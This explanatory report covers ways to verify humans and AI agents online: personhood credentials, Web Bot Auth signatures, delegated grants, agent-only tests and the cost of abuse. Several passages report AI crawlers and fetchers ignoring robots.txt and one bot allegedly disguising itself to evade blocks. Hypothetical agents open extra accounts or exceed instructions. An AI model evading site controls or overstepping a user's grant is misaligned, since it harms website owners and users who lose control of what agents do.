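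To get a credential, the traveller shows the issuer evidence that she is a person and has not enrolled before. Adler and colleagues discuss three kinds of evidence: an identity document such as a passport, a measurement of the body such as an iris scan, and vouching by people already enrolled. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but poor evidence that she has not enrolled before, since a person with two circles of friends might enrol through each. If the issuer uses passports, it can record that the traveller's passport number has been used without recording which credential she received.

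When the issuer is satisfied, her phone creates a private key, *s*, and a matching public key. She keeps *s* secret. The issuer adds her public key to its list of valid keys and allows her only one entry.

Later, an airline asks whether she is a person. She could prove it by showing her public key, but then every website would see the same key and could use it to combine their records about her. Instead, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the airline that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is "I know a private key that matches one of the public keys on the issuer's list". The airline cannot tell which key is hers.

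The proofs for credentials use algebra, but a simple example shows how a proof of this kind is possible. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and want to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. Your friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Your friend ends up convinced, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

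The airline also needs to know whether she already has an account. For this, her phone computes a pseudonym that is different for every service:

*N* = *H*(*s*, name of the service).

Here *H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, but nobody can practically work back from the string to the input. If the traveller returns to the airline and tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same *N*, and the airline refuses. A discussion forum has a different service name, so her phone produces a different *N* there, and the airline and the forum cannot tell that they share a visitor by comparing their pseudonyms. The zero-knowledge proof must also show that she computed *N* from the same *s* that matches a key on the list, because otherwise she could make up a new *N* every time.

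A platform can also let each person open more than one account. To allow three, it could accept *H*(*s*, name of the service, *i*) with a proof that *i* is 1, 2 or 3. A person could then open up to three accounts without the platform being able to tell that they belong to the same person.

Her phone has to create *s*, because an issuer that knew it could compute her pseudonym on every service. If she loses the phone and the issuer has kept no record of which key is hers, it does not know which one to cancel before giving her a new one. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, so that she would not have to wait long for a replacement. But a new credential with a new *s* also gives her new pseudonyms, so an airline's ban on her would end when her old credential expired. An issuer could carry the old secret over at renewal, but anyone who had stolen it would then keep their advantage.

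The scheme depends on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break advanced cryptography. AI could do neither in 2024, when Adler and colleagues wrote. The cryptography depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard, so an issuer would need a way to change its algorithms and replace every credential if someone found a weakness.

### Who issues such credentials now

World ID, the best-known system of this kind, photographs a person's eyes with a device called the Orb and checks whether the same irises have been enrolled before. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that led World ID's development. *Personhood credentials* has three corresponding authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI. The paper says it doesn't endorse World ID.

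Adler and colleagues report that World ID, then called Worldcoin, had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. Its rivals were much smaller. Proof of Humanity had roughly 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena had several thousand. World ID has grown since then, but even three times its 2024 total would be 18 million people, while Reddit has 121.4 million daily users, according to PPC Land. A platform of that size cannot require a World ID without shutting out most of its users. Reddit is considering it only as one option, although Huffman has said that "the internet needs verification solutions like this".

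Regulators have objected to how the project collects iris scans and recruits people. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in March 2024. In January 2025 Brazil's authority barred it from paying people for iris scans, and that May Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. Adler and colleagues note that some governments later lifted their restrictions. Paying people to enroll may also make bots harder to control, because a person who enrolled for a small sum and has no other use for the credential may be willing to let someone else use it for another small sum.

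Governments could issue credentials to far more people, since they already issue passports and driving licences. Adler and colleagues recommend building on these documents, and mention that British Columbia already issues a similar credential called the Person Credential.

### Proof of a name

Unlike the other proofs, an identity document gives the holder's name. If a bot causes harm and the platform knows its operator's name, the victim can sue and the police can investigate. A personhood credential only allows the platform to ban the holder.

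But most websites do not need a name, and storing copies of passports exposes their users to theft. Reddit calls government ID the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" of its options, and would use it only where the law requires, as in Britain and Australia. The usual online check, a selfie with an ID document, is also getting weaker. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a driving licence, and that abusers can buy genuine photographs of people holding their passports.

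A digital wallet can reduce how much a person has to reveal. European Union law requires every member state to offer its people an EU Digital Identity Wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds official documents in digital form and can present a single fact from them, such as that the holder is over 18. Adler and colleagues count it among the projects that aim to disclose as little as possible. A website may still be able to trace someone who proves only one fact, by recognising the same digital document when they use it again. Adler and colleagues note that how long a digital ID stays valid may affect how easily others can connect its holder's activity.

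The wallet could also bring back the problem with phones that lack Google's software. One specification in the EU project's public code repository listed device checks that use Google's and Apple's attestation services. A contributor urged the project to drop them in the discussion *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*. If wallets require these checks, two American companies will help decide which phones Europeans can use to prove things about themselves.

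In 2024 China's Ministry of Public Security and internet regulator proposed a national network identity, which Adler and colleagues cite as a system for linking online activity to legal identities. It came into force in July 2025 and is formally voluntary. A person registers through a government app and receives a network number, which websites can accept instead of a name and identity number. The number hides the person's identity from the website, but the state knows whose it is. A personhood credential must also prevent its issuer from tracing its use.

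### Lending a credential to a bot

A personhood credential shows that an enrolled person took part in opening an account, but not who is using it a week later. The holder can give the account to an AI agent, sell it, or rent out the credential so someone else can open an account. She could rent out the credential without handing over her phone, because a bot operator's software could forward a platform's request to an app on the phone, which would send back the proof. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever one credential can open many accounts, much like today's CAPTCHA-solving farms.

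Whether it pays to rent credentials depends on how much an account is worth. Suppose a tout buys 2,000 concert tickets through 500 accounts. If the ticket seller allows one account per credential, the tout needs credentials from 500 people. At £10 each for the day, they cost him £5,000, or £2.50 a ticket. If he makes £40 on each ticket before paying the rent, the rent takes about 6% of his £80,000, so he will rent them.

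A seller of fake reviews is in a different position. If one review brings in £2 and the website allows one per credential, he loses £8 every time he rents. In general, if a platform allows *k* accounts per credential, each account is worth *v* to the operator, and the rent is *r*, renting pays when

*kv* > *r*.

If renting a credential costs £10 and each account earns £2, the fake reviewer makes a profit only if the website allows more than five accounts per person. The same credential could therefore stop most fake reviews but do little to stop a ticket tout. The ticket seller can make touting harder by lowering the limit to two tickets per credential, which doubles the rent per ticket to £5 and means the tout has to find 1,000 people.

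Finding people willing to lend their credentials may be the harder part. Software can open another 10,000 accounts overnight, but a tout who wants another 10,000 credentials has to recruit 10,000 people, any of whom might talk. Adler and colleagues also expect a limited supply to push up prices, because people will hesitate to rent out their only credential if a ban would end their own access. That is plausible for a service they use, but someone who never goes to concerts loses nothing when a ticket seller bans her. Her pseudonym there has no connection with her pseudonyms elsewhere, which protects her privacy but also prevents the ban from following her to other services.

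Issuers and platforms can make lending a credential less convenient by setting short expiry dates, or by asking the holder at unpredictable times to prove that she is present and still has the credential. A lender would then have to stay near her phone, and would presumably charge more. Honest users would have to answer the same requests, though, and a paid lender can answer them too. Platforms can also watch for accounts that are active at all hours, as Adler and colleagues suggest, but credentials were supposed to make this kind of behavioural detection less necessary.

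Personhood credentials are least effective against someone using a few persuasive accounts. The Zurich experiment on Reddit did not need thousands of identities, and a small team that wants to argue under a dozen names needs only a dozen friends willing to lend their credentials.

A person may also have good reasons to hand a credential to an agent. Adler and colleagues want websites to accept an agent that can show there is a real person behind it. If a traveller sent an agent to book a flight, the airline would not learn her name, but it could limit how many agents she sends and suspend her if they cause trouble. It could also reject a second account the agent tried to open to claim a new customer's discount, because both accounts would have the same pseudonym. But the credential would not stop the agent from booking the wrong flight or spending too much, because it does not show what she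 has allowed the agent to do. The airline would need to see the limits she set, and a bot's signed identity would help it know whose agent it was dealing with.

### Exclusion, surveillance and the power of issuers

Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that around 850 million people have no official identity document, so credentials based on passports would exclude them at first. Refugees might struggle to get or keep a credential, and older people may find the process confusing. Adler and colleagues reply that platforms can accept credentials from several issuers, including some that don't require documents, and can keep credentials optional for basic services. They add that a credential might be easier to get than an official digital identity for online transactions, which some 3.3 billion people lack. But optional credentials can become necessary in practice. If a forum shows verified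 members' posts first, few people will read posts by anyone without a credential. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that readers may discount what unverified people write, or even treat it as disinformation.

People may also fear that a credential will let governments follow them. The cryptography prevents some of this, since neither the issuer nor the websites can connect one pseudonym with another. But if the police seize the traveller's phone and extract *s*, they can compute her pseudonym for any forum and ask the forum whether it has an account under it. Ordinary tracking through cookies, network addresses and the browser fingerprints described in the previous section also continues. A dishonest website could collect people's passport details by claiming that they must upload a passport to renew the credential. People who don't trust the system may keep quiet even if the cryptography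 works perfectly, because very few of them can check it.

An issuer decides who counts as a person, and could misuse that power. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, which would make their posts easier to dismiss. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist and use them to run a Sybil attack. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits and open-source software, and suggest that a consortium of governments and other organisations might oversee the system. Audits would help detect invented people, since anyone who can see the list of public keys can count them. Counting would expose an issuer that had listed more keys than the country has adults, but it wouldn't reveal a few thousand extra keys among 50 million.

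Their main safeguard is to have several issuers, so that a person who distrusts one, or is rejected by it, can go to another. This weakens the limit on accounts. If a ticket seller accepts three issuers that cannot compare their lists, each person can hold three credentials, and the tout who needed 500 people needs only 167. Adler and colleagues accept this because an operator who can get three credentials per person is still far easier to contain than one who can get 100. Issuers that rely on the same identity document could check privately whether someone had already used it with another issuer, but then a person who had chosen one issuer to avoid another would have to trust both.

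## Can bots be made to identify themselves?

An honest operator can make its bot recognisable to any website that checks, but no technical method can make a dishonest operator do the same. For 30 years bots have identified themselves with a line of text that anyone can copy. A draft standard called Web Bot Auth replaces that line with a digital signature, which stops impostors from using an honest bot's name. The signature does not show that a user approved what the bot is doing, and an operator who wants to hide a bot can leave the signature out.

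### robots.txt and user-agent strings

When a browser or bot requests a page, it usually names itself in a line called the user-agent string. OpenAI's crawler for collecting training text, for example, calls itself GPTBot. Website owners can leave instructions for bots in a file called robots.txt, a practice that Calvano, in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025), dates to 1994. With these two lines, an owner asks GPTBot to stay away from the whole website:

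```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Both the name and the file depend on good faith. Anyone can write "GPTBot" into a bot's user-agent string, and any bot can ignore robots.txt. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that websites also use the string to decide how to display a page, so an agent that works in Chrome has a good reason to call itself Chrome. Some operators publish lists of the network addresses their bots use, which exposes crude impostors. But many operators rent those addresses from cloud companies, and buying their own is expensive.

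The big AI companies' crawlers have mostly obeyed robots.txt. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a test in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all obeyed it. Other researchers found more mixed behaviour. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put robots.txt files on their own servers and found that compliance varied by type of bot. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites a finding that compliance was moderate and that some violations came from bots using another bot's name.

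TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and content licensing to websites, reported in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that 13.26% of AI bot requests went against robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier figure. The share had reached 30% by the fourth quarter, according to Digiday, and ChatGPT's was the highest at 42%. TollBit profits from concern about this, and it counts every request for a forbidden page, even if the bot's operator never promised to obey the file. Its report on the first half of 2026 uses a different measure. About 15% of the page-fetching agents it identified at European websites reached forbidden pages, PPC Land (2026) reports, and ChatGPT's fetcher did so on nearly half of the websites that had named it.

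Much of this comes from a disagreement about what robots.txt covers. When ChatGPT opens a page to answer someone's question, the request comes from a fetcher called ChatGPT-User, not from GPTBot. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to such requests because a person asked for the page, and in December 2025 it removed the promise to comply from its documentation. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, and Google's documentation says that fetchers acting for a user generally ignore the file. Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey it. An airline therefore cannot rely on robots.txt to keep out a traveller's agent, even if the agent's operator is open about what it does.

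Some bots also appear to hide when a website turns them away. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that Perplexity was using undeclared user-agent strings and changing networks to fetch pages from websites that had refused its declared crawler. Perplexity disputed this and said Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Outsiders could not easily settle the dispute because they had only text labels and network addresses to go on. Agents built into browsers are even harder to identify by their user-agent strings, because they show up as Chrome in TollBit's logs.

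### How a bot signs a request

Web Bot Auth uses a pair of keys, as a passkey does, but a company rather than a person holds the private key. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote the current draft.

Suppose a company called TravelBot runs the traveller's agent. It puts its public key on its own website, at a fixed address that ends in `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. When the agent looks up fares, it sends the airline a request like this one, with the long values shortened:

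```
GET /fares?from=LHR&to=LIS HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://travelbot.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@target-uri"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796464800;expires=1796464860;
    keyid="k7Qd...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mB4x...:
```

The first two lines are an ordinary request for fares from London to Lisbon. `Signature-Agent` tells the airline where to find TravelBot's public key.

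`Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the agent has signed: the method (`GET`, a request to read something), the full address of the page, and the `Signature-Agent` entry, so that nobody can swap in another company's address. The two long numbers are times, in seconds since the start of 1970. The agent made this signature at 10:00 UTC on December 5, 2026, and it expires one minute later. `keyid` identifies the right key if TravelBot has published several, and `tag` marks the signature as Web Bot Auth. The last line is the signature, which only someone with TravelBot's private key could have produced.

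The airline fetches the public key, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature and the expiry time. The signature may pass or fail, or the airline may be unable to check it because TravelBot's website is down. Meunier and Major advise websites to distinguish a failed check from one they couldn't complete, since an outage isn't evidence about whether the bot is honest. The airline then applies its own policy. It might allow TravelBot ten searches a minute, send it to a page made for agents, or refuse it.

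How much protection this gives depends on what the agent signs. The draft allows it to sign little more than the name of the website and the address of the key. Anyone who got hold of such a request could attach its signature to a different request to the same airline until the signature expired, and the recommended maximum is 24 hours. A signature that covers the full web address and expires after one minute is far less useful to a thief, but it still doesn't cover what the agent types into a form. To protect the passenger's name and card details from tampering on the way, the agent also has to add and sign a hash of the form's contents, which the draft leaves optional.

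A stolen private key is a bigger problem, because the draft has no way to cancel a key at once. TravelBot can remove the matching public key from its website, but the airline will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until it refreshes its copy of the public key. The draft's example lets websites keep a copy for a day.

A signature also doesn't show what the bot is for. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose that each operator publish a "card" with the bot's name, a contact address, its purpose, how many requests to expect, and whether it acts on a user's request or crawls by itself. Anyone could host a registry, which would be a list of links to these cards. Operators fill in their own cards, so the information may be wrong, but a website can compare it with what the bot does. If TravelBot's card lists ten requests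 a second and the airline counts 400, the airline has grounds to complain and can use the contact address on the card.

### A standard behind schedule

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, is working on Web Bot Auth. The IETF approved the working group's charter on October 23, 2025, according to its group history. The charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, called for the group to send its main specifications for approval by the end of April 2026 and its practical advice by the end of August. The group missed both deadlines. The IETF's record for the draft shows the first official working-group version on September 1, four months after the first deadline. In early September, the group's page listed no documents for any of its milestones.

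Some of the delay comes from a dispute about whether websites ought to identify bots at all. At a meeting in Montreal in November 2025, so many participants questioned the plan that the chairs dropped the detailed presentations and went back to asking what problem the group was meant to solve. According to the IETF's minutes (2025), Daniel Gillmor objected that a consumer group's price-checking bot has to see what an anonymous shopper would see, and that a shop could show it a different price if it had to identify itself. Gillmor also feared that signatures would give well-funded companies easier access while everyone else still had to find ways around blocks. Another participant, Alissa Cooper, doubted that website owners care who runs a bot, rather than how it behaves.

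Eric Rescorla, one of the critics, has since co-written an alternative, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026). The system resembles the personhood credentials of the previous section but counts bots instead of people. An operator first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that it is a real company or charge it $100. The bot can then prove to the airline, without giving its name, that it has the anchor's endorsement. In return it receives a credential for a limited number of requests. As with a personhood credential, the bot has a separate pseudonym for each website, which keeps it from getting a second credential there, though only for a set period.

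The airline could hold every bot to, say, 600 searches an hour, but it could not ban TravelBot alone or find out afterwards whose bot had caused a problem. Rescorla and Barnes accept these limits in order to keep websites from choosing among bots. They also warn that an operator can register many times if registration is cheap. At $100 each, 500 endorsements would cost a tout $50,000, but an anchor that only checked for a web address would do little to stop him. The IETF's agenda for July 2026 gave the signed and anonymous proposals 40 minutes each.

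### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that whoever controls a particular web address vouches for the key that signed the request. It doesn't by itself show who that is, whether a user authorised the action, or whether the action is acceptable. If the airline knows that travelbot.example belongs to a company with an office and a phone number, the signature is enough to hold someone responsible. If someone registered the address this morning, the airline learns only that it could recognise the same party tomorrow, and nothing prevents that party from dropping the address and registering another.

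TravelBot's signature would look the same whether the traveller had asked for a flight to Lisbon, a thief had broken into her TravelBot account, or the agent had misread a pop-up and was booking the wrong day. The IETF group's charter excludes checking the user's identity, and Meunier and Major leave authorisation and delegation to other standards. A signature also doesn't make a request acceptable. TravelBot could sign a thousand attempts to guess a customer's password, and every signature would be valid, although the airline would at least know which address to block.

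### Showing what the user has allowed

To show that a user approved an action, an agent needs a delegation, which is a grant of limited authority that others can check. A user can also authorise an agent by giving it a password or card number, but this authorises everything at once, and the user can take it back only by changing the password or cancelling the card. A better grant names one agent and a narrow job, expires soon, and can be cancelled on its own.

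Suppose the traveller wants the agent to buy a suitcase for up to $200 at one shop. Her phone shows her the terms, she approves them with a fingerprint, and the phone signs them with her private key.

| Term | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | TravelBot's public key | A thief who copies the grant cannot use it without TravelBot's private key |
| Shop | luggage.example | Any other shop should refuse it |
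| Limit | $200 in total, with tax and delivery | The shop subtracts each purchase |
| Goods | Luggage | The shop refuses a gift card |
| Expiry | 18:00 on Friday, December 11 | A forgotten grant does no harm later |
| Number | 4471 | She can cancel this grant and keep her others |

At the checkout, the agent presents the grant and its own signed request. The shop checks the traveller's signature, confirms that the agent holds the key named in the grant, and asks the service that tracks cancelled grants whether number 4471 is still valid. If the agent buys a suitcase for $140, $60 remains, so the shop refuses if the agent then tries to add a $75 bag.

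The limit is easy to enforce here because only one shop has to keep count. If the grant covered any shop, ten shops that did not share records could each let the agent spend $200, for a total of $2,000. A wider grant therefore needs a third party, such as the traveller's bank, to keep the running total. The bank would then see everything the agent bought under the grant.

South and colleagues set out a general scheme of this kind in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". One token (a signed piece of data) identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and lists what the agent may do. They also suggest turning permissions that people state in ordinary language into fixed rules that software can enforce and auditors can inspect.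 This translation has to be right, because every later check will enforce any mistake in it. For example, the software might turn "Get me a decent suitcase, nothing crazy" into a limit of $800 when the user meant much less.

Payment companies have moved faster than the IETF, perhaps because they already bear part of the cost of fraud. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on Web Bot Auth. It lets shops recognise registered agents, link them to the customers they act for and control how they pay, according to Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *ACAPTCHA*. In September 2025 Stripe and OpenAI introduced a payment token that works for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time, much like the suitcase grant. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol the same month. It requires the user to sign a "mandate", which covers the finished shopping basket if she is present, or her conditions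 if she wants the agent to buy something later without her.

Payment limits are easier to enforce than limits that a shop has to check, because the bank or card network can decline a $210 charge even if the shop knows nothing about delegation. But they don't prevent actions that cost no money. The agent from the first section, which opened a second account to claim a new customer's discount, would have stayed well under its spending limit. To stop it, the grant would have to specify whether the agent may open accounts, and the airline would have to check. A grant also cannot ensure that the agent chooses a good suitcase. It limits the damage from an agent that exceeds its instructions, and gives the user, the shop and the bank a record to use in any dispute.

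In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun early work on agent identity. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing standards such as OAuth to their agents. In the same month NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative that includes research on agent identity. The concept paper was published for comment and is not binding. It is mainly about agents inside organisations, where an employer can decide which agents exist, a power that a public website such as an airline's does not have over its visitors.

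### Tests that admit only agents

A few websites are meant for AI agents and need to keep others out. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, a person can pose as one. In March 2026, Xu, Li and colleagues designed a reversed CAPTCHA for such sites, called aCAPTCHA. The visitor has to read three passages of technical prose and answer a question about each within 15 seconds. The test excludes simple scripts, which cannot understand the passages, and people, who cannot read them fast enough.

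The researchers tried the test on one agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, in 20 sessions. Its median time was 7.1 seconds a passage, and it stayed within the time limit in 18 sessions (90%), regardless of whether its answers were right. A wrong answer ended a session early, and the researchers recorded 47 of a possible 60 rounds, so at least seven sessions must have ended before the third passage. The researchers didn't test any people, but calculated from published reading and typing speeds that a person would need at least 148 seconds a passage. That is probably right for someone working unaided, but a person can have an agent pass the test and then take over the account.

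*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026), published in October by two of the same researchers, describes a test aimed more at scripts than at people posing as agents. Companies now offer search, shopping and payment services through channels built for agents, and a script can flood such a channel with junk at almost no cost. The visitor must answer a question about a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, which software assembles from templates with randomly chosen names and values. Eight AI models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly (96.5%), using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process and AI companies charge for). Two simple scripts got 4% and 21% right.

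A 21% success rate is too high if the website allows retries. The better script needed about three thousandths of a second per question, so it would get in almost instantly, after about five attempts. Xu and Li suggest discarding questions that simple scripts can solve, and a website could also limit attempts. They acknowledge that an abuser can also have a model pass the test once and then let a script do everything else, which is harder to prevent. More frequent tests would prevent it, but honest agents would also have to take the test more often.

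Agents might also be recognised from their behaviour, without having to take a test. In one study, four classifiers sorted visits to a copy of a shopping website into people, scripts and agents, with an average accuracy of 95.8%. None mislabelled any of the 24 human test visits, but two mistook more than 40 scripted visits for agents. Only 12 people took part, and the human test visits came from four of them, so the results are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would work on the public.

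Both tests are meant to establish what kind of visitor has arrived. Neither identifies the visitor's operator or user, so a tout's agent would pass as easily as the traveller's. The tests may be useful to a service that wants to reserve its capacity for agents, but they don't protect against abusive agents.

### Bots that do not sign

The tout has good reason not to sign, because a signature would link his 500 accounts to one web address, and he uses that many to avoid being linked. Meunier and Major say their method "targets honest clients that want to be recognised". They add that a site can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, since people's browsers don't sign either. The IETF group has also ruled out work on telling unsigned bots from people.

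Signatures protect the names of honest bots from impostors like those HUMAN Security found. If OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's fetcher signed every request, a website could safely reject any unsigned request that claimed to come from it. Impostors would then have to pretend to be something else, most obviously an ordinary Chrome browser. Signed telephone calls have a similar limit. The signature can show which number a call came from, but not whether the caller is honest.

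Supporters of signing can reply that websites need not catch every abuser, because they can encourage honest operators to sign by giving unsigned bots lower limits or no access. Cloudflare partly does this by blocking bots it has not verified by default. A bot that breaks its rules can lose verified status across more than 20% of web domains, which the company calls "a deterrent with teeth". Losing that status is a serious threat to OpenAI or Google, but it doesn't deter a tout who never had it and whose bot passes for a person.

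The threat depends on detection because a website must treat unsigned people well. Suppose the airline allows a signed agent *s* searches a minute and a person *h*, and blocks an unsigned bot with probability *q*. A bot that poses as a person can then expect (1 − *q*)*h* searches, so an operator who cares only about searches will sign if

*s* > (1 − *q*)*h*.

If signed agents get 10 searches a minute and people get 30, the airline has to catch more than two thirds of unsigned bots before operators do better by signing. If it raises the agents' limit to 20, it only has to catch more than a third. So a website with mediocre detection can still persuade honest operators to sign if it offers them useful access. But if it refuses all agents, operators do better not signing unless it catches every unsigned bot. The tout also does better not signing, whatever limit the airline offers, because it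 would close his accounts as soon as he signed for them.

Current practice often gives operators an incentive to disguise their bots. Since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents from pages with advertisements on domains new to its network. An agent that identifies itself there is blocked, but one that looks like Chrome may get through. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare's free tools stopped only Manus, and an operator who saw that result would reasonably conclude that Manus was blocked because it gave its name.

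Widespread signing would still make the remaining unsigned bots easier to judge. Suppose a website detects 100 unsigned automated visits, 80 from honest agents and 20 from abusers. Blocking them all would mostly hurt honest users. If nine in ten honest agents start signing, 8 honest visits and 20 abusive ones remain unsigned. Abuse then makes up 71% of the group instead of 20%, so the website can be much stricter with unsigned bots. But it would have to find those 28 visits among visits from people, and anyone it mistook for a bot would face the stricter treatment too.

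Some honest agents would also be among the 28. Someone who runs an open-source agent on a laptop would need a web address and a key to sign its requests, and the address could identify her to every website the agent visits. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to an individual for this reason, and advise anyone who wants a bot to stay unidentified not to use their method. Anonymous credentials would suit her better if an anchor were willing to register an individual.

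## Can raising the cost of automation limit abuse?

Higher costs can limit abuse that earns very little each time, such as posting fake comments, but they rarely stop a thief or a ticket tout, who may earn hundreds of dollars from one success. An operator who hides his bots still has to pay for phone numbers, internet connections and solved puzzles. Websites can add charges, but honest visitors usually face them too.

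An operator who is after money will carry on as long as

*pV* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* is what a success is worth to him, and *C* is what an attempt costs. Suppose a website adds a charge *t* to every attempt, in money, waiting time or computing. This stops him once *t* is greater than *pV* − *C*. Ordinary visitors leave if *t* is greater than *w*, the most they will put up with. The charge therefore works only if

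*pV* − *C* < *t* ≤ *w*.

Fake comments leave some room for such a charge. About €10 buys 200 of them on a typical social media post, or roughly five cents each, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). If a seller spends one cent on each attempt and four in five get past the moderators, he earns an average of four cents per attempt and keeps three. A charge worth four cents would then make him lose money, and most people would probably accept it as a wait of a few seconds. The seller could raise his prices, though, so in the long run *V* depends on what the comment is worth to his customer.

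Now suppose a thief tries stolen passwords on an airline's login page. One in 100 works, and each one that works gives him air miles worth $500. An attempt is therefore worth $5 to him on average, and no airline could charge its customers $5 to log in. The airline would do better to lower *p* by requiring a passkey, or *V* by holding every transfer of miles for two days and emailing the customer.

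Small charges can still hurt thieves who rely on huge numbers of attempts. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, counted 193 billion attempts to log in with stolen passwords in 2024, according to Ousat and colleagues. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, the thieves would have paid $193 million.

### What abusers pay now

Puzzles add almost nothing to an abuser's costs. The seven solver services that Ousat and colleagues tested charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand puzzles, or at most half a cent each.

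A phone number costs more. Vendors rent one out just long enough to receive the code that a platform texts to each new account. Researchers at Cambridge track these prices daily for more than 500 platforms. Their averages give more weight to offers with more stock, according to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*. The table shows averages for the year to July 2025, by the number's country and, separately, by platform.

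| Country | Price per code | Platform | Price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| Britain | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

One of the researchers, Jon Roozenbeek, called the costs "absolutely trivial", The Jerusalem Post reported. The cheapest codes can cost more than their listed price, because many don't work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a vendor gives no refunds, 10-cent codes that work 21% of the time cost an average of 48 cents per working code.

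The researchers attribute Japan's and Australia's high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one. These barriers help most on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see which country a number comes from. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, probably because people running influence campaigns needed local numbers. The researchers found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram, where someone can open an account with a cheap Russian number and use it to post about an American election.

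Ready-made accounts cost far more than the codes. In a survey of the shops that sell them, DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) lists new X accounts at $9 and accounts with Amazon's cloud service at $30 to $70. These are asking prices, and some of the shops may be cheating their customers.

Operators also rent household internet connections so their traffic appears to come from ordinary homes. Oxylabs' *Buy Fast Residential Proxies* advertised these connections from $4 per gigabyte in October 2026, and Bright Data's *Residential Proxies Pricing* from $5.88.

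The cost of running an AI agent depends mainly on the model. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds, and processes 8,000 tokens of page text and instructions at each step, would use 2.88 million tokens an hour. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $2.90. A small open-weight model might reduce this to tens of cents an hour, and one of the strongest models could raise it above $20.

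An agent that uses $2.90 of tokens an hour and takes five minutes to open an account costs about 24 cents per attempt. An American phone code adds 26 cents, ten megabytes of traffic through a household connection adds 4 cents, and solving a puzzle adds at most half a cent. Each account therefore costs about 55 cents, or $1.10 if half the attempts fail after the operator has paid for everything. Replacing the agent with a script that works on that website would save the operator the 24 cents.

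The tout from earlier sections would therefore pay about $550 for the 500 accounts he needs. He expects to make £80,000 from the tickets, or £160 per account. To stop him by price alone, the ticket seller would have to charge about £160 to open an account, which is more than most fans would pay for a ticket.

### Paying with computing time

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that anyone sending an email should first have their computer solve a problem that takes effort to solve but almost none to check. This idea is now called proof of work. In hashcash, a later and better-known version, the computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and runs them through a hash function. It keeps changing the number until the result, written in binary, starts with *k* zeros. This takes 2*ᵏ* tries on average, but the recipient can check the answer with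 one. Each answer works for only one recipient, so emailing a million people takes a million answers.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard a proof-of-work problem would have to be to stop spam. They put the cost of running a spammer's computer at no more than $1 a day and assumed he wanted another $1 in profit. Spammers were then charging advertisers about 0.005 cents per email, but had once charged 0.1 cents and could do so again. About three recipients in 100,000 bought something, so an advertiser could afford 0.1 cents per email if each sale brought in $33.33, and sellers of fake medicines made more than that. At that price, the spammer makes $2 a day by sending 2,000 emails. To keep him from sending more, each email has to take 86,400 / 2,000 = 43.2 seconds of computing.

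The average computer sent about 60 ordinary emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so a limit of 2,000 a day was about 33 times normal use. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even the problems whose solving time varied least between computers ran four times faster on some than on others. This reduced the margin to a factor of about 8.

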